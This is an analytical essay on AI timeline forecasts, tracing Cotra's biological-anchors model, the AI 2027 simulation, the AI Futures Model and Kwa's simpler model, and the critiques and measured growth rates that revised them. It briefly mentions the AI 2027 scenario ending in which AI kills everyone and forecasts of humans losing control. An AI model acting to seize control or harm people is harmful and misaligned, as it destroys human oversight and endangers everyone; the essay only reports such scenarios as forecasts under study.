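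The table gives Cotra's medians and the largest reduction in each that she thought better algorithms could achieve by the year 2100. A comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes both sets of figures from her report.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Greatest reduction from better algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 100-fold | 5% |
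| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 100,000-fold | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The weights are Cotra's judgement of how plausible each comparison is. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.)

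### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, up to the limits in the table. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

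A simplified calculation for the medium horizon shows how these fit together:

1. With 2020 algorithms, training takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
2. By 2044, algorithms have reached their limit of a 1,000-fold reduction, which leaves 3 × 10^31.
3. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. After nearly ten halvings of the price it buys about 8 × 10^19, so the training run costs about $390 billion.
4. If the US economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of its output in 2044 is about $430 billion, so somebody can afford the run.

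A year earlier, the run would still have been too expensive. Cotra's model repeated this calculation for a wide range of training requirements around each anchor and combined the results using the weights. The resulting median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### An upper limit or a best guess?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* compared Cotra's method to a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs does not help estimate how much the other needs. He expected the first human-level AI to use methods that Cotra's parameters did not describe. He suspected that if developers only enlarged the GPT design, it would stop improving not far beyond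 GPT-3. He also cited a joking law that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, as Cotra had.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model describes, but argued that if this method becomes affordable by some date, somebody will probably have used it or found something cheaper by then. The model therefore gives a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Karnofsky contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also admired Cotra's report, praised it by comparing it to climate models.

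In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky added that Cotra had made the same argument herself and that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions she did not make. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 had held up well, because it would be impressively close if transformative AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

The upper-limit argument is good, and faster progress than Cotra assumed does not weaken it. But Karnofsky also used the model to limit how early transformative AI could plausibly arrive, which an argument about how late it could arrive cannot support. He gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, and had little sympathy for anyone who gave it more than 50% by 2036.

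Karnofsky and Cotra also both adjusted the result by judgement. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if AI had not arrived by 2060. He normally uses that phrase for a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. Cotra saw reasons to think her probabilities were too low, and some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were. She still used them as a central estimate, after weighing what she called "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations".

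The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's complicated model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also thought she had spent her time on the wrong things, saying that she had based her forecast of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image recognition and had admitted spending less time on that forecast than on any other main component.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it gave single values to inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) has to grow a trillionfold, or by 12 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who is certain that it grows 3.6-fold a year will conclude that this takes 22 years. A forecaster who thinks annual growth of 2-fold, 3.6-fold and 6.5-fold are equally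 likely will conclude that it takes 40, 22 or 15 years. The median is still 22 years, but there is a one in three chance that it takes 15.

Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs. Scott Alexander tried it in 2022. He assumed lower maximum spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in hardware prices, but faster algorithmic progress, and he changed several weights. The median date for transformative AI moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Because some of his changes pushed the date later and others earlier, the small overall shift does not show that the model is robust or how much any one change mattered.

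### Effective compute grew much faster

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He used John Crox's comparison of the growth rates assumed by Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. The assumed growth rate for physical computing power, given below, is implied by the other two assumed rates.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
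|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP and a typical requirement in Cotra's model was around 10^35, so developers had about 12 orders of magnitude to cross. The time this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the growth rate:

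- At 3.6-fold growth, 12 / 0.556 = 22 years.
- At 10.7-fold growth, 12 / 1.029 = 12 years.

Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error, since correcting that input alone reduces the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in physical computing power reduces them to 18. The forecast of spending was fairly good, which is impressive for a report written before the boom in data centres.

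Counting from 2020, the two calculations give 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. That growth has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough check on the cost of a single training run.

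The same division gives a date for each anchor, if we ignore Cotra's limits on algorithms and her expected slowdown in spending:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The comparisons with worms and genomes, which critics had found absurd, did little harm to the forecast. At the assumed growth rate, a thousandfold error in the training requirement moves the date by about five years. Alexander reports that keeping just the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's forecast. Cotra had named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty, but an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait. The last dates in the right-hand column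 are probably too early, because spending cannot keep multiplying at this rate until 2037.

### One figure and two adjustments

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra suspected this rate was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving performance at a simple, well-defined task. She lowered it to roughly 1.3-fold a year and said some readers would want to raise it instead.

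If Cotra had used 1.7 unchanged, the 22 years would have become 18. Like Melton's counsellors, she made a calculated figure less accurate by adjusting it. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

Alexander concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project. In this case there were two mistakes about algorithms, one about how fast they improve and one about the limits in Cotra's table on how much they can improve. In the worked example, where algorithms reach their 1,000-fold limit by 2040, faster progress would not make the training run affordable any earlier unless the limit were also higher. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the limit around the end of 2026, but the training run would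 still cost about $390 billion in 2044, and nobody could afford it sooner.

The measured threefold rate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI has few data points and cannot fully separate better algorithms from better training data. If the true rate were twofold, crossing the 12 orders of magnitude would take 14 years, which is still much closer to the corrected forecast than to the original.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

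In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he estimated the training requirement the same way Cotra did but added the effect of AI on AI research. As systems take over research tasks, algorithms improve faster, so the next systems can take over more tasks. Including this feedback moved the median for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy focuses on how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

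Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, so that anyone could enter their own parameters. In early 2025 Crox did, and got about 2030. Alexander presents this as the result of putting in Epoch AI's measurements, but Crox had made two changes:

| Change | Date when AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
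| Measured growth in computing power and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change is based on data. For the second, Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He had some evidence for this from tests of AI systems on research tasks, but admitted that the figure was hard to establish. Using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute, he then calculated the requirement as 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. The 2030 figure is his average over a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario.

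Measurements alone therefore moved the date by five or six years, and a judgement about current systems accounted for most of the remaining change. In Crox's aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

### Repairable, but wrong when it mattered

The history of Cotra's model is probably the best argument for explicit models of AI. Outsiders found the mistake, measured its size and corrected it without replacing the whole model. If Cotra had given only a date, 2050, critics could have called it too late but could not have traced the error to a paper on image recognition. Nostalgebraist pointed to the weak input years before the data confirmed the error.

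But the published date mattered to anyone making decisions in the meantime. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median people were discussing in 2026. Yudkowsky goes further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He thinks Open Philanthropy, guided by Cotra's dates and Carlsmith's 5%, spent its money as if there were little hurry.

Commenters on the post disputed the effect on grants. One who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that about 30 years was a fair summary of its view in 2020. But he or she thought this made little difference to technical grants, because funders prefer to prepare for early arrival, when their money can do more. Another quoted a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky justified the focus on AI by saying it had a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra's report may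 also have shortened some people's timelines, since many readers then expected AI even later or had never thought about it. The harm to Open Philanthropy's grants seems smaller than Yudkowsky suggests, but a less confident model would have been a better guide.

Kokotajlo recalled in the same discussion that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people are starting from an intuition and choosing parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but thought that working with this one had changed his. Both were partly right, because the model could not establish in 2020 which date was correct, but it did reduce the disagreement to inputs that data could later settle.

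Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Cotra's on the date but further off on the mechanism. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find a better method first. That reasoning has held up well, but he mainly expected the better method, and in Alexander's judgement no such break from deep learning has occurred. Developers kept enlarging the same broad kind of system, and it improved far beyond GPT-3. Cotra correctly expected computation to drive progress but misjudged how fast it would do so.

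Yudkowsky's date is also hard to score because he never published a median. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. A commenter on his post gave him a median of 2028 to 2030 and compared it with Cotra's, which the commenter put at about 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. On that comparison, Yudkowsky wins if such AI arrives before 2037. Simply counting the years by which each date missed would move the dividing line to about 2042, which favours him more. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he did not know the date and that Cotra's was too late.

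The judgement that 2050 is too late still rests partly on current opinion, which changes quickly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how scepticism about early dates grew during 2025, and how many experts then began predicting in early 2026 that an explosion in AI capabilities was imminent. The measured growth rates are firmer evidence. They show that developers are approaching Cotra's training requirements faster than she expected, but those requirements could still be wrong.

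Cotra had shortened her timelines long before the retrospective. Cotra (2022) recalls that the model's 2020 results, a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, roughly matched her overall view at the time. Two years later her median was 2040. In January 2026 she made direct estimates for the end of that year, giving a 10% chance that AI would be doing nearly all AI research and a 0.5% chance that humans would have irrecoverably lost control. Within months, according to AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile*, she published a post called "I Underestimated AI Capabilities (Again)". Forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so when several in a row go the same way, the earlier ones were probably too small.

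## The AI 2027 timeline model and its successors

Cotra's model tracks what goes into an AI system, mainly computation, while newer models start from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, measures how long people take to do a range of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long people take rather than how long the system takes.

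The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The measurement is also rough for systems this capable, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure.

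In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If the doubling continues, AI systems will eventually be able to complete projects that take a programmer months, and companies could then use them to automate much of AI research.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which this happens during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their medians were somewhat later. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, built a simulation to justify the dates.

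### Ten doublings

The simulation forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version works like this:

1. The best system's 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes in spring 2025.
2. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months.
3. The superhuman coder arrives a few months after the horizon reaches a required length. Jurkovic's best guess for this was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was ten years.
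4. AI speeds up AI research along the way, which shortens the wait.

The computer drew most of these values at random from a range around each best guess and repeated the calculation many times. In a little over 40% of the runs, every doubling took equally long. In about as many, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which is faster than exponential growth. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, n doublings then take:

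T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months takes ten doublings. The table compares the two curves, leaving out AI's help with research and the few extra months at the end.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait with steady doubling | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
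| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 1.5 months | 19.8 | 89 months | 39 months |

In the first row, switching from the steady curve to the accelerating one moves the date from January 2029 to September 2027. The last column can never exceed 45 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time on the accelerating curve. This makes the other inputs matter much less. Raising the horizon required for a superhuman coder from 1.5 months to ten years adds 28 months on the steady curve, but only about eight on the accelerating one.

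### Six curves through the same points

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the simulation in June 2025, much of it about the accelerating curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which can learn short tasks from many online tutorials but have far fewer examples of year-long projects.

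Lifland and Jurkovic had also pointed out that horizons had recently doubled every 3.5 months, compared with seven months over the longer period. titotal replied that this could equally be a one-time boost or a new steady rate. They also took it as a sign of acceleration that AI companies had started releasing models sooner after training them, but this supports the opposite conclusion. If older models had waited longer for release, the trend in finished models was slower than the release dates suggested.

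titotal then noted how little the starting point mattered. Even if AI systems could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond, the accelerating curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the whole simulation, starting it at 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median did move, to 2035, because the other curves depend on the starting point as one would expect.

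METR had only 11 data points at the time, and many curves fit them. titotal drew six, endorsing none of them, and gave the date when each would reach the two required horizons:

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI helping research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
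| Gently accelerating growth | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

No superhuman coder arrived in mid-2026, which counts against the first two curves. The remaining curves were hard to tell apart early on from horizon measurements alone. When Opus 4.6 came out, ten months into the forecast, the 80% horizon would have been 70 minutes if it had doubled steadily every 4.5 months, and 78 minutes if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before. METR measured 70 minutes, but the measurement was far too imprecise to distinguish the two, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

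Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated version of the simulation, which began with the date when AI systems would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills. A curve they had fitted to past scores put this date between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal read the code and found that the simulation did not use the curve. Instead, it used a range that each forecaster had entered. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He replied that the curve had informed these ranges and that he strongly favours adjusting a calculated input by judgement.

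### In defence of a flawed model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. They dropped the argument about release dates and apologised for a widely shared graph of the forecast that had not come from the simulation. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. He argued that nobody had data on several factors that seemed important, and that guessing their size was better than leaving them out. He called the model the "least bad" one available and invited others to build a better one.

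He also argued that publishing a flawed model lets others correct it, as happened with Cotra's model and this one. But nearly a million people visited the website within weeks, and presumably few of them read the code. Describing the scenario as "research-backed" probably gave many of them more confidence in the 2027 date than the simulation justified.

One commenter shared Yudkowsky's suspicion that forecasters choose parameters to fit their intuitions, and Lifland admitted that he had probably done so unintentionally to some extent. Another commenter thought people should read the simulation as a check that the story did not contradict known trends, rather than as the source of the dates. The simulation served that more modest purpose reasonably well. Still, Kokotajlo had moved his median back to 2028 largely because of the modelling.

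titotal's strongest complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a "shoddy toy model". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted nearly all the technical criticism but defended acting on such models anyway. People who ignore the forecast are also relying on a model, an unstated one in which keeping one's current job is usually the right choice. If powerful AI arrives late, those who prepared early have lost some savings or a few years of a career, whereas being unprepared for an early arrival could be far worse. The writer also doubted that governments could find policies that work well whether they have three years or 30.

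This is a good reason to take early arrival seriously, but it doesn't require the accelerating curve, because steady doubling at the recent rate already reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2027. The same argument could be made for any other flawed model with an alarming date, so it can't help in choosing between models.

### One parameter and 21 years

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's median forecast became late 2029 and Lifland's early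 2032.

Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa had found that changing one of those 33 could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and the original simulation had fixed it at 10% easier.

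Kwa left out time horizons altogether. In the simpler model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so research goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and work twice as fast. At 90% they work ten times as fast, and at 99% they work 100 times as fast. As in Davidson's model, faster research then raises the share of tasks that AI does. Kwa chose to keep that share from ever quite reaching 100%, and to assume that AI doesn't get better at judging which experiments are worth running. Both choices make the forecast more cautious. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

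Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other forecasters' models and from asking around, and the project took about 15 hours. Still, the result depends little on any single guess. The predicted date for superhuman AI researchers would move past 2036 only if AI took over tasks slowly and further improvements in algorithms became much harder to find. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will give a date before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

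That seems too strong. Kwa's model assumes that the share of automated tasks will keep rising with effective compute, which can't be tested on earlier years because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. Some of the guesses also come from other timeline models, so agreement with those models is weak support. The small model is still better for most readers because they can understand its assumptions in a few minutes.

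### Three methods, one set of judges

Kokotajlo's median moved again in April 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR's newer measurements showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

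A rough calculation can separate the effects of the two changes. If the time horizon starts at Opus 4.6's 70 minutes and doubles at a steady rate, it reaches three working years after 12.3 doublings. That takes 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 49 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes another six months. About three quarters of the change therefore came from the shorter doubling time, which is based on data, and a quarter from the lower requirement, which is based on Kokotajlo's impression of one system.

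By August, the forecasters had lost some faith in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that they judge an Automated Coder would bring in. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version of it takes three of Kokotajlo's estimates:

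- AI now makes these programmers twice as fast.
- The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up.

The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for the first estimate varies widely. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave an average estimate of four. If the other two estimates are right, a true speed-up of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and a speed-up of four gives September 2027.

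All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. He says he guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results. That makes the agreement stronger evidence, but he chose the required horizon, revenue and speed-up himself, probably with one picture of an Automated Coder in mind. The physicists' three arguments about black holes were far more independent of one another. Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before he set his own parameters for the speed-up method.

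A fourth check compared AI 2027's numerical predictions with events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at 70 to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that 75% would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027. But progress varied widely between measures. A critic noted that the February grades put the speed-up of AI research at only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Company revenue later overtook the prediction. The research speed-up matters most for the forecast because the story depends on AI accelerating its own development.

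### What the forecasters change afterwards

Each forecaster combines the three methods using personal weights and then adjusts the result. These were their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that nobody slows AI development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
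| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same equations, so the gap of more than two years between the medians comes from their inputs and adjustments. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and suitable training data could run short. In 2025 he had also chosen a later date, 2030, than the December 2028 given by his version of the simulation. He now thinks 2030 looks better than the simulation's date. This is a rare case of an expert apparently improving on a formula, though Lifland had also chosen the formula's inputs.

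The measured inputs are test results, the growth of computing power and revenue. The forecasters use judgement to set the level at which coding counts as automated, the shape of the curve beyond the data, the weights and the final adjustment. Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would take 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

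So the dates largely reflect the opinions of the forecasters who chose the equations' inputs. The equations still have some use, because anyone who accepts a certain growth rate and a certain threshold must also accept the date that follows. They also produce near-term predictions that can turn out to be wrong, as one did in November 2026.

### A surprise in November

That month a METR team estimated that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though the team would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an acceleration that large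 by November below 4%.

All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The change was largest for Lifland, whose median in August for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

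Several forecast dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher come from extending simple trends. The rate of recent progress gives July or September 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they work give mid-2028. Another estimate uses only the AI Futures Model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, and their median is February 2027.

Discarding the futures that do not match what happened is reasonable if the model is basically right and reality is one of its unlikely cases. But a model that gave an event less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and then the few futures that match the event are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues consider several possible mistakes in the model and reach no firm conclusion. The simple trends are probably more reliable here, and most of them give later dates.

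Outsiders cannot check the acceleration estimate of 1.7 that caused the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can still run the AI Futures Model with a different acceleration, but to judge whether 1.7 is right, they have to rely on a few people who saw confidential documents.

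The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share of the acceleration is probably smaller, because Anthropic has very likely also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

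He also distrusts employees' reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12-fold in October. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. This figure understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but asking people what they would give up is a much better way to get a realistic number than asking how many times faster they feel. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the objection weakens its estimate less than it weakens the arguments of people who used the polls to explain the acceleration.

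Tadepalli adds that faster AI research would not show that AI will soon master other kinds of work, where useful data may be slow to collect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds a view closer to the forecasters'. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

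The AI Futures Project has at least revised its dates in both directions, moving them later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, whereas Cotra's revisions all went the same way. The project's newest forecast is also unusually easy to test, because it will be wrong if AI companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027, a date only 14 months away.
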